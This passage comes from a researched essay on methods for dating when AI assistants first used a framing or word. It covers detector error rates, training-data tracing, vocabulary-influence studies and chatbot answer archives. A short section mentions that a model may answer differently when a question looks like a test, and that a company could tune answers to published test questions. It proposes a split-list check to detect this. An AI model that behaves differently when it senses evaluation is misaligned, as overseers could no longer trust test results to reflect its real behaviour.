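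The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), also does the most to correct for such errors. It analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, treated flags on pre-2022 pages as false alarms, and used texts of known origin to measure how much AI writing the detectors miss. One detector, Open Pangram, was set to flag 1 percent of human texts in a standard test, but it flagged 4.5 percent of the pre-2022 English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the pre-2022 bilingual ones. It caught about 73 percent of fully AI-generated English texts and 36 percent of non-English ones. The estimate for non-English pages is much less secure because the detector makes more errors of both kinds on them.

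A simple version of the correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the detector caught 72.5 percent of AI text and had a false alarm rate of 1 percent, Pew's flagged share of 10 percent would imply a true share of about 13 percent. For the true share to be 32.8 percent, the detector would have to catch only 28 percent of AI text. Pew's setting raised fewer false alarms than the one Visokay and colleagues used, so it probably missed more AI text. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters. The two estimates are too far apart to treat either as exact, but both studies found steep growth.

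Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 29.5 percent of .com pages but only about 6 percent of .edu and .gov pages. Their estimate is 27.5 percent for pages from the least-linked sites and 11.6 percent for pages from the most-linked. They also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in about 9 percent, mostly at small local outlets. So the places where a new controversy may first appear are among those where it is hardest to know whether a person wrote the text.

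### What the label "human" can still mean

Mistakes about who wrote a web page can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose an unsigned page from March 4 describes an insurer's chatbot as unpaid labour. If an assistant wrote the page, counting it as human would wrongly give people the earlier date. If a person wrote it but the archivist excluded it because a detector flagged it, the assistant would wrongly seem to have used the framing first.

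A detector can't establish whether a single page contains AI text. If 32.8 percent of English pages contain AI text, and a detector catches 72.5 percent of them and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of the others, then about 89 percent of the flagged pages would contain AI text, as would 12 percent of the pages it passed. On a university website, where only 6 percent of pages contain AI text, the same error rates would mean that only about half of the flagged pages contained it. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers have reached no conclusion.

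The number of matching pages is also a poor guide to how many people had the idea. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were. If 30 pages with the labour framing appear in a week, 30 people may have thought of it, or a few people may have asked the same assistant for an article about the case.

The archivist can record the evidence that a human wrote each text, rather than assigning a single label. A text reliably dated before ChatGPT's release is almost certainly human, since earlier models produced very little of the web. For newer texts, dated drafts or a recording of a speech are stronger evidence than a byline, which is stronger than an unsigned page. The archivist can then check whether using only the best-supported texts changes the result.

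Drafts and detectors provide evidence about who wrote the words, but not about who thought of the framing. A columnist could ask a chatbot what is at stake in the insurer case, take the labour framing from its reply and write every sentence of the column unaided. A detector should then classify the column as human-written, and an editor who watched the columnist type it would agree. A relative who thought of the framing alone might ask an assistant to turn rough notes into a letter to the newspaper, and a detector could flag the whole letter. To tell the two cases apart, the archivist would need to request the columnist's chat history or the relative's notes before anyone deleted them.

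## What an earlier date proves about origin and influence

Suppose further searching moves both dates in the insurer case. A second library asked the assistant about the dead claims handler on March 3, the day after the local story appeared, and the notarised answer treats the chatbot as unpaid labour. The earliest human text found with that framing is now a March 11 post on a forum for claims handlers, rather than the March 26 newspaper column. The assistant appears to be eight days ahead. At least four explanations fit those dates, and more than one can be true.

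| Explanation | What it would mean | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfound human source | Somebody wrote the framing down before March 3 | Search more collections and ask people close to the case for dated notes |
| Retrieved page | The assistant took the framing from the web | Compare answers with search on and off, and read the saved pages |
| Older argument | The model learned the argument in training and applied it to new facts | Ask about older cases with search off, and search the training data if they are public |
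| Independent invention | The forum writer thought of it without the assistant | Ask for drafts and chat history, and see how many people think of it unaided |

### A human source that nobody has found

People can easily mistake an old result for a new one, as cases from mathematics show. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the site's open problems. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the model had found existing solutions in the literature, and "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Discussing a later case, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that people had afterward found earlier solutions to most of the Erdős problems AI had solved until then.

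AI systems have also produced new mathematics, including OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, which Epoch AI lists among recent results. So a claim to be first can be right, but people trying to refute it need to search for earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts did such a search for 50 AI-generated research documents. They judged that 24 percent paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it, without crediting it. Automated plagiarism detectors did not catch this borrowing adequately.

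Assistants can help with the search. Scientific American reports that two mathematicians used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine Erdős problems and partial solutions to 11 more. An archivist could ask several assistants for early examples of the labour framing, then open and date every page they suggest.

An earlier text may well exist even if the search finds nothing. The firm's employees had been using the chatbot for weeks, so the archivist might be 70 percent confident before searching that one of them had written the framing down somewhere before March 3. The search in the earlier calculation had a 52 percent chance of missing such a text, so finding nothing would lower the probability that it exists only to (0.7 × 0.52) / (0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3), or 55 percent.

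### A retrieved page or an older argument

The local story was already online when the second library sent its question. Suppose the library sent the same prompt 40 times, and the labour framing appeared in seven of the 20 answers with search on and six of the 20 with search off. The assistant evidently did not need to retrieve a web page to produce the framing. If the framing had appeared only with search on, its source might still have been missing from the saved pages, because an assistant may retrieve pages that it does not cite.

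Since retrieval is unlikely, the next source to check is the model's training, where the older essays on dead labour and "spectral labor" could have supplied the argument. The archivist can ask the assistant, with search off, about a university that keeps teaching with a dead professor's recorded lectures. If the labour framing appears about as often as it does for the insurer, the assistant is probably applying a general argument to any case it is given.

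Epoch AI cites Tao on a similar problem in mathematics, "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. The insurer answer would fall somewhere in the middle, since it applies an old argument to new facts, as columnists often do. If the older essays rule out the assistant as the originator of the labour framing, they also rule out the forum writer. Which of them first applied it to the insurer remains open.

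### Independent invention by people

To find out how obvious the framing is, the archivist can describe the case to people who have not heard of it and ask them what is at stake, in person so that nobody consults a chatbot. If 14 out of 100 mention unpaid work, and 50 people on the forum have independently thought about the case, at least one of those 50 would almost certainly have come up with the framing unaided. If none of the 100 mention it, influence from the assistant becomes more plausible.

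The forum writer's own records are better evidence of where the writer got the framing. If the writer made the same argument in a message to a friend on March 2, the assistant's March 3 answer could not have been the source and would no longer be the earliest known example. A March 10 chat in which an assistant offered the framing would suggest that the writer got it from the assistant, unless the writer had suggested it first.

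A chat history without the framing would be less conclusive, because people also read AI text outside chatbots. For example, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* estimates that over 15 percent of UK parliamentary motions in 2026 contain at least one AI-generated paragraph.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

A few developers publish everything their models learned from, which makes it possible to look for an answer's sources directly. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI. It compares an answer with 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

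1. Find every passage in the answer that also occurs word for word in the training data, keeping only the longest version of each match.
2. Keep the most distinctive passages. The software multiplies the frequencies of a passage's tokens, so long passages with rare words get the lowest scores, and it keeps the lowest-scoring ones. An answer of 450 tokens keeps up to 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each passage.
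4. Merge overlapping passages and duplicate documents.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the question and the whole answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the training text in advance, much like the words in a dictionary. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool traced the line "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

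Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the same words from many places. The lack of a match also proves little, because the tool finds wording rather than ideas. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables and functions. In longer snippets, the new names broke up the matching passages, and the true source no longer ranked first. The tool would fail in the same way on an answer that paraphrased an essay.

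Outsiders can't use this method on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because it requires the full training data, which their developers keep private, though the developers could run it themselves. An archivist can establish that an essay was on the public web before a model's training cutoff, but not that the model learned from it. Influence functions, an older technique, estimate how much each training example affected an answer, but they require access to the model's internal calculations and too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

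OLMo can still stand in for another company's model. If OLMo produces the labour framing and its training data contain the essays, it could have learned the argument from them. The other company's model may have reached the argument differently.

### Picking a winner from thousands of phrases

The insurer case might have come to the archivist's attention only because the assistant seemed to be early. Suppose an archive tracks 2,000 new phrases that assistants and people began using at about the same time. If the gaps between their first-detection dates follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten days, the assistants will appear to lead by eight days or more for about 420 of the phrases. Someone could therefore collect hundreds of such cases even if assistants had no overall tendency to use new phrases first.

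Uneven sampling makes this worse. Suppose that, starting on the same day, the assistant and human writers both use the labour framing in 5 percent of what they write about the case. The archive collects 15 answers a day, as in the weekly plan above, and people publish two searchable texts a day. On average, the framing will turn up in the archive after 1.3 days and in human writing after ten. It will appear in the archive first about 88 percent of the time, although neither side led.

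To correct for this, the archivist can draw two answers at random from each day's 15, find the first date the framing appears, and repeat this 1,000 times. This would hardly change the result in the insurer case, because about a third of the second library's answers contained the framing, so even two answers a day would usually include it within a day or two.

A further check uses *placebo phrases*, which are phrases that people demonstrably introduced, such as a term from a court ruling, and that are about as common as the phrase under study. The archivist removes the known source from the human collection and dates each phrase in the usual way. Whenever the chatbot archive appears to have a phrase first, the result is wrong, because a person introduced it.

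Suppose the archive appears to lead by at least eight days for 18 of 100 placebo phrases. In a similar test, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) counts the target among the candidates. Doing the same with the labour phrase gives a p-value of (18 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 19 percent, so an eight-day lead is weak evidence that the assistant used the phrase first. The test also works for framings if coders apply an equally broad matching rule to each one.

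The archivist should also count the cases in which people used a framing first. Suppose that among 60 framings chosen by a fixed rule, the earliest dated example comes from the archive in 33 cases and from people in 21, with six ties. If both sources were equally likely to be first in each of the 54 untied cases, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13 percent of the time. Reporting only the 33 would make the assistants look far more original than the evidence warrants.

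### A verdict on the insurer case

On this evidence, the assistant did not offer the labour framing before people did, because the essays came first. It may still have been the first to apply the framing to the insurer. Its March 3 answer is the earliest example in the records searched, but there is a 55 percent chance that an earlier human text exists, and the placebo test shows that such leads often arise by mistake.

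The assistant's answer most likely came from an older argument in its training data, since the framing appeared almost as often with search off as with it on. The forum poster could have come up with the same framing independently. The archivist has no evidence that the assistant influenced the post unless the poster's chat history contains some.

A fair published statement would read, "In the collections we searched, the assistant applied the labour argument to this case eight days before the earliest human text. We do not know whether it was the first to do so, and we found no evidence that the writer took the argument from it."

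### Vocabulary before and after ChatGPT

A source can influence others without being first. English speakers used "delve" for centuries before ChatGPT existed, but ChatGPT used it so often that researchers could look for an effect on people's word use. Their studies compare how common a word was before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) applied this approach to the abstracts of biomedical papers. It identified 379 words, most of them matters of style, that became unusually common in 2024. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used the same words to estimate how many papers had help from AI. They extended each word's trend from 2018–2022 to predict how common it would have been without chatbots. In December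 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33 percent. If q is the observed share and p the predicted one, the share of abstracts with AI help is at least

(q − p) / (1 − p)

For "these", that is 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent. This is a minimum because it assumes that every AI-assisted abstract contains the word. Combining many marker words brings the estimate closer to the true share, and the combined estimate for full papers reached 89 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues caution that the predictions become less reliable as more time passes since ChatGPT's release, partly because people may copy or avoid a chatbot's style in their own writing.

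Such figures show that AI helped to write the papers, but not that the scientists adopted its vocabulary. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, found that words overused by GPT-4.1 became 15.1 percent more common in news writing on average from 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, while comparison words became 4.5 percent less common. Journalists, too, could have picked up the words themselves or pasted in AI-written text.

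Unscripted speech is much less likely to contain pasted text. Yakura and colleagues transcribed podcasts, used software to select 824,634 episodes of spontaneous conversation, and built a *synthetic control* for each word, which is a weighted blend of other words whose use had followed the same course in the six years before ChatGPT. The blend predicts how often people would have used the word if ChatGPT had not appeared. The researchers excluded close synonyms and words that ChatGPT clearly favoured or avoided, since its release might have affected those too.

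Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44 percent more common in science and technology podcasts than predicted, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 22 to 63 percent. None of the 100 placebo words the researchers tested departed as sharply from its prediction. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight less common. The researchers also tried 28 false release dates, each more than 18 months before the real one, and found no comparable rise.

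The effect on "delve" did not last. In the six months to April 2026, the latest in the data, speakers on science and technology podcasts used the word 15 percent less than predicted. People had begun to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less.

An experiment with 496 people tested the influence directly. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58 percent of cases and the alternative in 23 percent. Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

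Smaller studies show why a list of striking examples can't establish a trend. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) examined 20 AI-associated words in 22.1 million words of podcast conversation. Fourteen became more common, five of them significantly, but "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. Anyone tracking only those two would have concluded that people were moving away from chatbot language.

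A before-and-after average can also hide when a change began. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) examines 146,239 press releases from US congressional offices. Of the 262 offices with enough releases in both periods, 75.6 percent used more em-dashes in 2023–2025 than in 2021–2022. The quarterly figures stayed flat through 2024 and rose only in 2025, but the two-period comparison alone could make the increase look like an immediate effect of ChatGPT.

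### From words to framings

A framing of a new controversy is harder to trace to an assistant than the word "delve" is. Researchers can recognise "delve" by its spelling and count it in decades of old text, and they know when ChatGPT came out and how strongly it preferred the word. They have none of these advantages with a framing, which people can express in many ways. There is also no earlier period to compare, since nobody discussed the insurer's chatbot before the insurer built it. Yakura and colleagues had six years of data from before ChatGPT's release, while the second library's answer came one day after the news. Events can also make a framing popular without an assistant, as a lawsuit over the dead woman's wages would.

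Software can now detect some AI ideas in human prose. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on paraphrased outlines of documents so that it would learn from their ideas more than from their wording. In one test, 17 computer science students and faculty members wrote 50 stories, in person, from outlines of AI-generated stories. The detector flagged 68 percent of these stories as containing AI ideas, while Pangram, which judges the prose, flagged 8 percent. Such a tool might raise suspicions that a long column on the insurer contains AI ideas. But it estimates only whether ideas resemble those of AI in general, and cannot show which assistant supplied them or when.

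No published study appears to have dated a framing from an archive of chatbot answers and followed it into human writing. The closest research on uptake follows topics within a single writing session. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. In most sessions, a GPT-3-based assistant that took one side offered suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97, and the odds that it appeared in text the participants wrote themselves by 1.65.

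In interviews with 19 other participants, people described rewording the assistant's suggestions but keeping the framing. One said, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." A search for the assistant's phrases would miss this kind of influence.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not strictly establish causation. The assistant based its suggestions on what a person had already typed, so someone who had started writing about addiction was probably more likely to see a suggestion about it. The assistant was also deliberately one-sided, and its topics, such as bullying and loneliness, were already familiar.

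Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for changes in people's ideas over a longer period. They used software to extract concepts from about 838,000 conversations with GPT models and measured the variety of users' moral, political and religious concepts. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three model changes they could test. The result was weaker (p = 0.07) when they followed individual heavy users and controlled for other influences. They call this early-stage evidence because something else may have changed at the same times. A fall in variety also doesn't show which ideas spread or whether they came from the chatbot.

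An experiment could test more directly whether an assistant leads people to use the labour framing. Researchers could randomly assign people to discuss the insurer with an assistant that presents the case either as unpaid labour or as a question of inheritance. A week later, everyone would write, without an assistant, about a film studio that reuses a dead actor's voice. Coders who did not know the assignments would record how each person framed the studio's actions. If people who had been given the labour framing used it more often than the others, the assistant would have influenced them, even though other people had thought of the argument years before.

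## The public archives that exist and what they lack

The archivist and libraries in the insurer case are hypothetical, but the Internet Archive has begun similar work. This San Francisco non-profit has saved web pages since 1996, and anyone can look up old versions in its Wayback Machine. In *Inside the old church where one trillion webpages are being saved*, published by CNN in November 2025, Gold reported that the Archive was also experimenting with capturing ChatGPT answers and the AI summaries above Google's search results. Its staff were writing hundreds of prompts a day based on the news and recording the prompts and outputs.

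### Ask Me Twice

By July 2026 the Internet Archive had a project called Ask Me Twice. Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, outlined it for a working session at DWeb Camp 2026. The project sends "a growing number of different kinds of questions" to many chatbots around the world on a schedule. The Wayback Machine stores the prompts and replies, including sessions with several turns, and the Archive wants to make them available to researchers, journalists and policymakers. Graham called the project a work in progress and asked for help.

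The Internet Archive lists Ask Me Twice on *Wayback Machine Labs*, a page for its smaller projects, with the description "What did the AIs say and when did they say it?" Neither this listing nor Graham's outline specifies the assistants, the countries, or how often the project repeats a question. Without those details, outsiders can't tell what it means if a framing is missing from the captures.

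The more times the Archive repeats each question, the fewer questions it can cover. With 500 prompts a day, it could ask 500 different questions once each, but it would often miss framings that an assistant uses only occasionally. If it instead collected 20 answers to each question from each of four assistants, it could cover only six questions a day.

The Archive has advantages that a university team would struggle to match. According to Gold, the Wayback Machine saves a page's underlying code to try to replay the page later, and the Archive keeps copies of its collection in several parts of the world. It can also save the pages that an assistant cites, unless publishers block it. But for Ask Me Twice the Archive both asks the questions and dates the answers, so an independent timestamp would still be useful. Peter Todd's timestamps for the Archive's 750 million files suggest that the collection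 is not too large for this.

TV Side-by-Side, another project on the Internet Archive's Labs page, could help with the search for human sources. It compares how more than 80 television stations around the world covered the same day and links to the broadcasts. A guest on a morning programme may use a framing before any columnist writes it down, and a text-only search would miss it.

The Archive's Swiss sister organisation plans to keep the models as well as their answers. *Humanity's Memory* (heise online) describes the organisation's Gen AI Archive as a joint project with the University of St. Gallen under Professor Damian Borth. Alvy (2026) reports in *El Archivo de Internet de Suiza* that the project aims to archive every version of all current and future AI models, but that there was little to see in May. To archive closed models, the project would need the companies to hand over the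 weights.

### ChatLog

University researchers started keeping daily answers much earlier. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) sent the same 1,000 questions to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day from March 5, 2023. The questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers had 207 days of data when they submitted their paper, or 621,000 answers if they kept all three daily answers to each question. The periods they analysed span 212 calendar days, so five days are missing.

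They also asked the model 38,730 questions from existing tests every month, on tasks such as recognising sarcasm or spam. Most of those answers are a few words long, so the daily collection is more useful for studying how a chatbot presents a subject.

Tu and colleagues used the daily answers to look for changes in the model. One measure, the share of words in an answer that also appeared in a human-written answer to the same question, averaged about 29.6 percent from May 10 to June 27. It fell to 24.6 percent on June 28 and stayed there until the data ended on October 2. They found almost no difference between the two halves of each stable period. A smaller shift had occurred on March 24. The researchers connect both shifts to OpenAI's practice of moving the name gpt-3.5-turbo to a new version about two weeks after a version change.

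ChatLog therefore works well as a set of control questions. If the model uses a framing a tenth of the time, three answers have only a 27 percent chance of including it, but a week's 21 answers have an 89 percent chance. The steps show which weeks researchers can safely combine. However, the questions came from a dataset published in 2019, so none could have been about a dispute that began in 2023. ChatLog also added "explain like I'm five" to every question, which probably discouraged the longer arguments in which a less obvious framing might appear.

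### The Copilot election dataset

*A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers*, by Romano, Angius and colleagues, contains 5,561 pairs of prompts and answers about the October 2023 Swiss federal election and state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. The researchers collected them in English, German, French and Italian between August 21 and October 2. Copilot, previously called Bing Chat, had no official API, so they automated a web browser. Each session started without search history, used a home internet address in Switzerland or Germany, and had its language and region set to match a local voter's.

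Political scientists, communication researchers and journalists helped write the prompts, which the study's researchers sorted into categories such as daily questions about voting, policy topics and candidates. During the collection, newspapers reported an allegation that Hubert Aiwanger, Bavaria's deputy prime minister, had distributed an antisemitic leaflet as a schoolboy. The affair became one of the campaign's main topics, and the researchers added questions about it.

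Those additions are a small real example of questioning a chatbot about an emerging controversy, and they show two of the problems with doing so. The researchers added the questions because the affair had already become important, and by then many people had commented on it. One of the prompts also asked about Aiwanger's "latest scandal", a phrase that treats the matter as misconduct. Romano and colleagues explain that they needed such wording to distinguish the new affair from his earlier controversies, but a description of the allegation could have done the same without the word "scandal".

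Thirteen experts coded 1,374 of the answers, mainly for accuracy. They found factual errors in 30 percent and judged 31 percent fully accurate. In the rest, Copilot evaded the question. They marked 7 percent of the answers as politically imbalanced, a category that includes both using one party's framing and leaving out other parties' positions. Copilot challenged the question's framing in only five answers. The experts didn't code which framings Copilot used, but the full answers are public, so other researchers can recode them.

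The dataset includes the addresses of the pages Copilot cited, but not their contents. For some answers, it also includes the search query Copilot sent to Bing. Few archives keep these queries, although they can help locate the source of a framing. If a user had asked an assistant about the dead claims handler, and the assistant had searched for "unpaid wages chatbot dead employee", the idea of unpaid work would have been present before that search returned any pages.

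### Five datasets against the requirements

The table compares ChatLog and the Copilot dataset with AI Watchman's refusal counts, the 2024 US election survey by Cen and colleagues, and Vasilyev's 30-day study of the chat apps.

| | ChatLog | Copilot dataset | AI Watchman | Cen and colleagues | Vasilyev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | From March 5, 2023 | August 21 to October 2, 2023 | From 2025 | July 23 to November 12, 2024 | September 13 to October 12, 2026 |
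| Topics | General questions from a Reddit forum | Three Swiss and German elections | 421 social topics | US election, with unrelated controls | 40 presidential actions and 15 reforms |
| Text | Full answers | Full answers | Copied encyclopedia text or a refusal | Answers of up to 128 tokens | Scores and short comments |
| Repetition | Three answers a day | 1.6 answers per prompt on average | One answer per round | Daily or weekly, in 22 versions | Two runs a day |
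| Interface | API | Website | API | API | Chat apps |
| Saved sources | None, as the model had no search | Addresses only | None, as the prompt supplies the text | Most models had no web access | None requested |
| Outside timestamp | None known, only GitHub releases | None known, only a later Zenodo deposit | None known | None known | None known |
| Continuation | Updates promised in 2023 | Ended | Running in August 2026 | Ended | Ended |

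None of these datasets could settle the insurer case, even if the case were real and the dates matched. It would have been outside the scope of the election surveys, and ChatLog's list never changes. AI Watchman would have asked models to copy a text about the subject. Vasilyev's method could cover a new issue, but a 100-character comment has room for one reason at most, and the first reason an assistant gives is often the most familiar.

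Readers would also have to take the dates mostly on trust. GitHub and the research repository Zenodo give files a public date, but it shows only when they were uploaded. Romano and colleagues deposited their data after collection ended, so the deposit can't prove that a particular answer dates from September 1. Nobody has a reason to suspect them, since they were studying accuracy and had nothing to gain from making Copilot's answers look earlier than they were. An archive used to claim that a chatbot framed an issue first will face more suspicion.

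Ask Me Twice comes closest to what researchers need to find new framings, because it asks a growing range of questions on a schedule and keeps the whole exchange. For researchers to date framings from these captures, the Internet Archive would need to publish when it first asked each question, how many answers it collected and which attempts failed. Metaxa and Engler describe earlier efforts to save chatbot conversations as isolated and limited in time. A three-month dataset, for example, can only help with a controversy that begins during those three months.

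### Chats that users made public

The Wayback Machine also holds chatbot conversations that users shared by clicking a button, which gave each chat its own web address. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 of these conversations on archive.org. Many of the users may not have understood that strangers could read their chats.

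These chats are evidence of real use, which scheduled questions cannot provide. If a customer of the insurer had shared a chat from March 4 in which the assistant brought up unpaid labour, it would show that at least one member of the public had received the framing. The shared page would also show whether the customer had mentioned wages first, though it might not show what the assistant remembered from earlier chats.

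Shared chats are a poor basis for estimating how often an assistant uses a framing. Most people never share any, and those who do tend to choose answers they find useful, funny or shocking, so unusual framings are likely to be overrepresented. The capture date also gives only the latest possible date of the conversation.

The collection was also temporary. *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine* describes how Hakan listed 101,464 captured ChatGPT pages and began downloading them with a script, which saved more than 10,000 in about three days. When Hakan returned a few days later for the rest, every request failed because all the chats had been removed. Anyone who had based a claim on one of the missing pages could no longer point readers to an independent copy.

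Hakan's first list contained only 20,903 pages because an error in the search pattern skipped about 80 percent of them. A similar error could go unnoticed and make a search for an early framing return nothing.

Removing the chats was reasonable because people tell chatbots private things. Someone asking about the dead claims handler might be her sister, and the chat might include family disputes or details of the death. An archive could ask users to donate chats and publish only the relevant passage, but then readers couldn't check whether the user had introduced the framing. It would be better to have a few independent coders read the whole chat in private and publish their findings with the passage. Privacy is hardly a problem when archivists ask the questions themselves. Romano and colleagues avoided personal data by asking only general questions and questions about public figures.

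### Cost, law and blocking

An archive costs much more to run if it captures answers with web search. When Tu and colleagues began ChatLog, OpenAI charged $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, so 3,000 answers a day would have cost $1.80 if each question and answer together came to 300 tokens. At the prices the Institute for Strategic Dialogue paid for answers with web search, the same number would cost between $51 and $525 a day. An archive could ask most control questions without search and spend the savings on new issues.

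Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and foundations and universities to build shared monitoring systems. They also recommend federal funding through the US National Science Foundation. With a shared system, ten universities would not each have to pay to ask chatbots the same election questions. But the record would then depend on one budget and one set of scripts, so the partners should also collect a few answers independently.

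Even well-funded archivists face legal risk, since some social media companies have already taken legal action to discourage research. Metaxa and Engler propose a *safe harbour*, a law protecting people who audit or monitor language models or study their users. They also want universities to be ready to defend their researchers. A safe harbour law could stop a company from suing an archivist, but the company could still close the archivist's account unless the law also required access.

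The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines with more than 45 million EU users to assess risks to elections and publish transparency reports. According to Romano and colleagues, Microsoft's first report on Bing, from November 2023, mentioned Copilot once and did not explain how the company would limit the chatbot's risk to elections. They cite legal research that accepts automated test accounts as a way to collect data when a company offers no API, which supports their method but does not bind a court.

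Blocking automated visits can leave an archive incomplete even when nobody objects to the archive. Microsoft used CAPTCHAs to stop such visits, and the chatbot's web address sometimes showed only the ordinary search engine, probably because the company was testing the interface on some visitors. Romano and colleagues got answers to 3,433 of their 3,515 planned prompts, but with far fewer repetitions than they had hoped for. They also put less effort into French and Italian because of the disruptions.

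A gap in the first week of a dispute has the same effect as a late start, so an archive should log the date of every failed attempt to collect answers. It could also ask the chatbot's company for an approved account, which would reduce blocking but reveal who was asking. Asking the same questions from a few ordinary accounts would show whether the approved one received special treatment.

### When companies know the questions

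Publishing the question list lets others repeat the work, but it also lets companies prepare. Even with good intentions, a company could add a standing instruction for a sensitive question or train its next model on an approved answer. After Romano and colleagues released preliminary findings with 12 problematic answers, Microsoft recommended Copilot's more restricted "Precise" setting for sensitive topics. The website kept "Balanced" as the default, so the advice probably changed little for most users. If Microsoft had instead corrected the 12 answers, a repeat of the test would have shown an improvement that might not have extended to other questions.

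A model may also answer differently when a question looks like a test. Writing questions the way ordinary users do should reduce this, as should changing the wording from time to time, though each change makes new answers harder to compare with older ones.

An archivist can test whether a company adjusts its assistant for published questions by dividing a question list at random, publishing one half and keeping the other secret. If only the answers to the published half change after publication, the company has probably made such adjustments. If the answers to both halves change, an ordinary update is more likely.

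The archivist can keep a question secret from the company only until asking it. Anyone with access to the company's logs could notice an account that sends the same 40 questions every Monday at nine. Spreading the questions over several accounts and irregular times would make the pattern less obvious. The best protection is to ask about a controversy in its first days, when the company has had no time to prepare an answer.

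### When the archive becomes a source

An archive can also change what it is trying to record. Suppose the archivist publishes the March 5 answer the next day, and a columnist reads it in the archive. The assistant would have influenced the column only because somebody archived its answer. Another assistant could retrieve the same page, or a later model could train on it. By summer, several assistants might describe the chatbot as unpaid posthumous labour because of one answer that no ordinary user ever received.

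Sources disagree about whether AI companies take text from the Wayback Machine. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an August 2025 report by The Verge in which Reddit says it caught AI companies scraping its data from there. Graham, quoted on the Internet Archive's blog, calls publishers' fears "understandable, but unfounded". According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the Archive monitors traffic, uses filters and limits downloads.

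Both accounts could be true, because a slow crawler may still be able to copy some pages despite limits on bulk downloads. Even a few copied pages could matter for an archive of chatbot answers, since a search tool can pick up a framing from a single page. The limits also slow researchers who want to analyse the whole collection, so the Archive would have to give them another way to access it.

The archivist can label every published answer as machine-written and ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore the request. A distinctive random string in each file would help to detect copying, because a later model that can complete the string has almost certainly learned from the archive. Failure to complete it would prove little, because models do not memorise everything in their training data.

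### Delayed release, hidden questions and company logs

Delayed release temporarily prevents most of this feedback. The archivist timestamps the day's hashes immediately but keeps the questions and answers private for, say, six months. In the insurer case, the March 5 answer would become public on September 5. Until then, no columnist could take the labour framing from the archive, and no search tool could find it there.

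Because of the delay, a researcher who wants the forum poster's chat records from March may not know to ask for them until the March 5 answer is released in September, when the poster may have deleted them. The public would also wait six months to learn that an assistant was giving one-sided answers about a current dispute. An archive could let a small group of outside researchers see the answers immediately, on condition that they publish nothing until the release date.

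An archivist can also *commit* to a hidden question by publishing a hash of the question before asking it and revealing the text later. Anyone can then confirm that the archivist did not rewrite the question after seeing which framing became popular.

A hash alone doesn't hide a predictable question. For example, an archive that combines 20 technologies with 10 areas of life has only 200 standing questions. Someone who knows the template can instantly hash them all and see which match the published hashes. The archivist should therefore add a long random string to each question before hashing it, and reveal the string together with the question. Guessing the question is then not enough to reproduce the hash.

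Neither method can recover an answer to a question that no archivist asked. Company logs could, because they record conversations from before any archivist had heard of the controversy. If the logs survived, researchers could search for every answer about the insurer since March 2, count how many people received the labour framing and check which model produced each answer. They could also see how often users brought up the dead woman's wages themselves.

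Metaxa and Engler warn against relying on companies for data. They say social media companies cooperated with outside researchers only intermittently and half-heartedly, and that AI companies have similar reasons to avoid criticism. They also note that Stanford's index of transparency among AI developers has declined. They argue that companies would benefit too, since outside research can improve their products and reputations. Companies whose assistants perform well may find this persuasive, but those with something to hide would still have little reason to open their logs.

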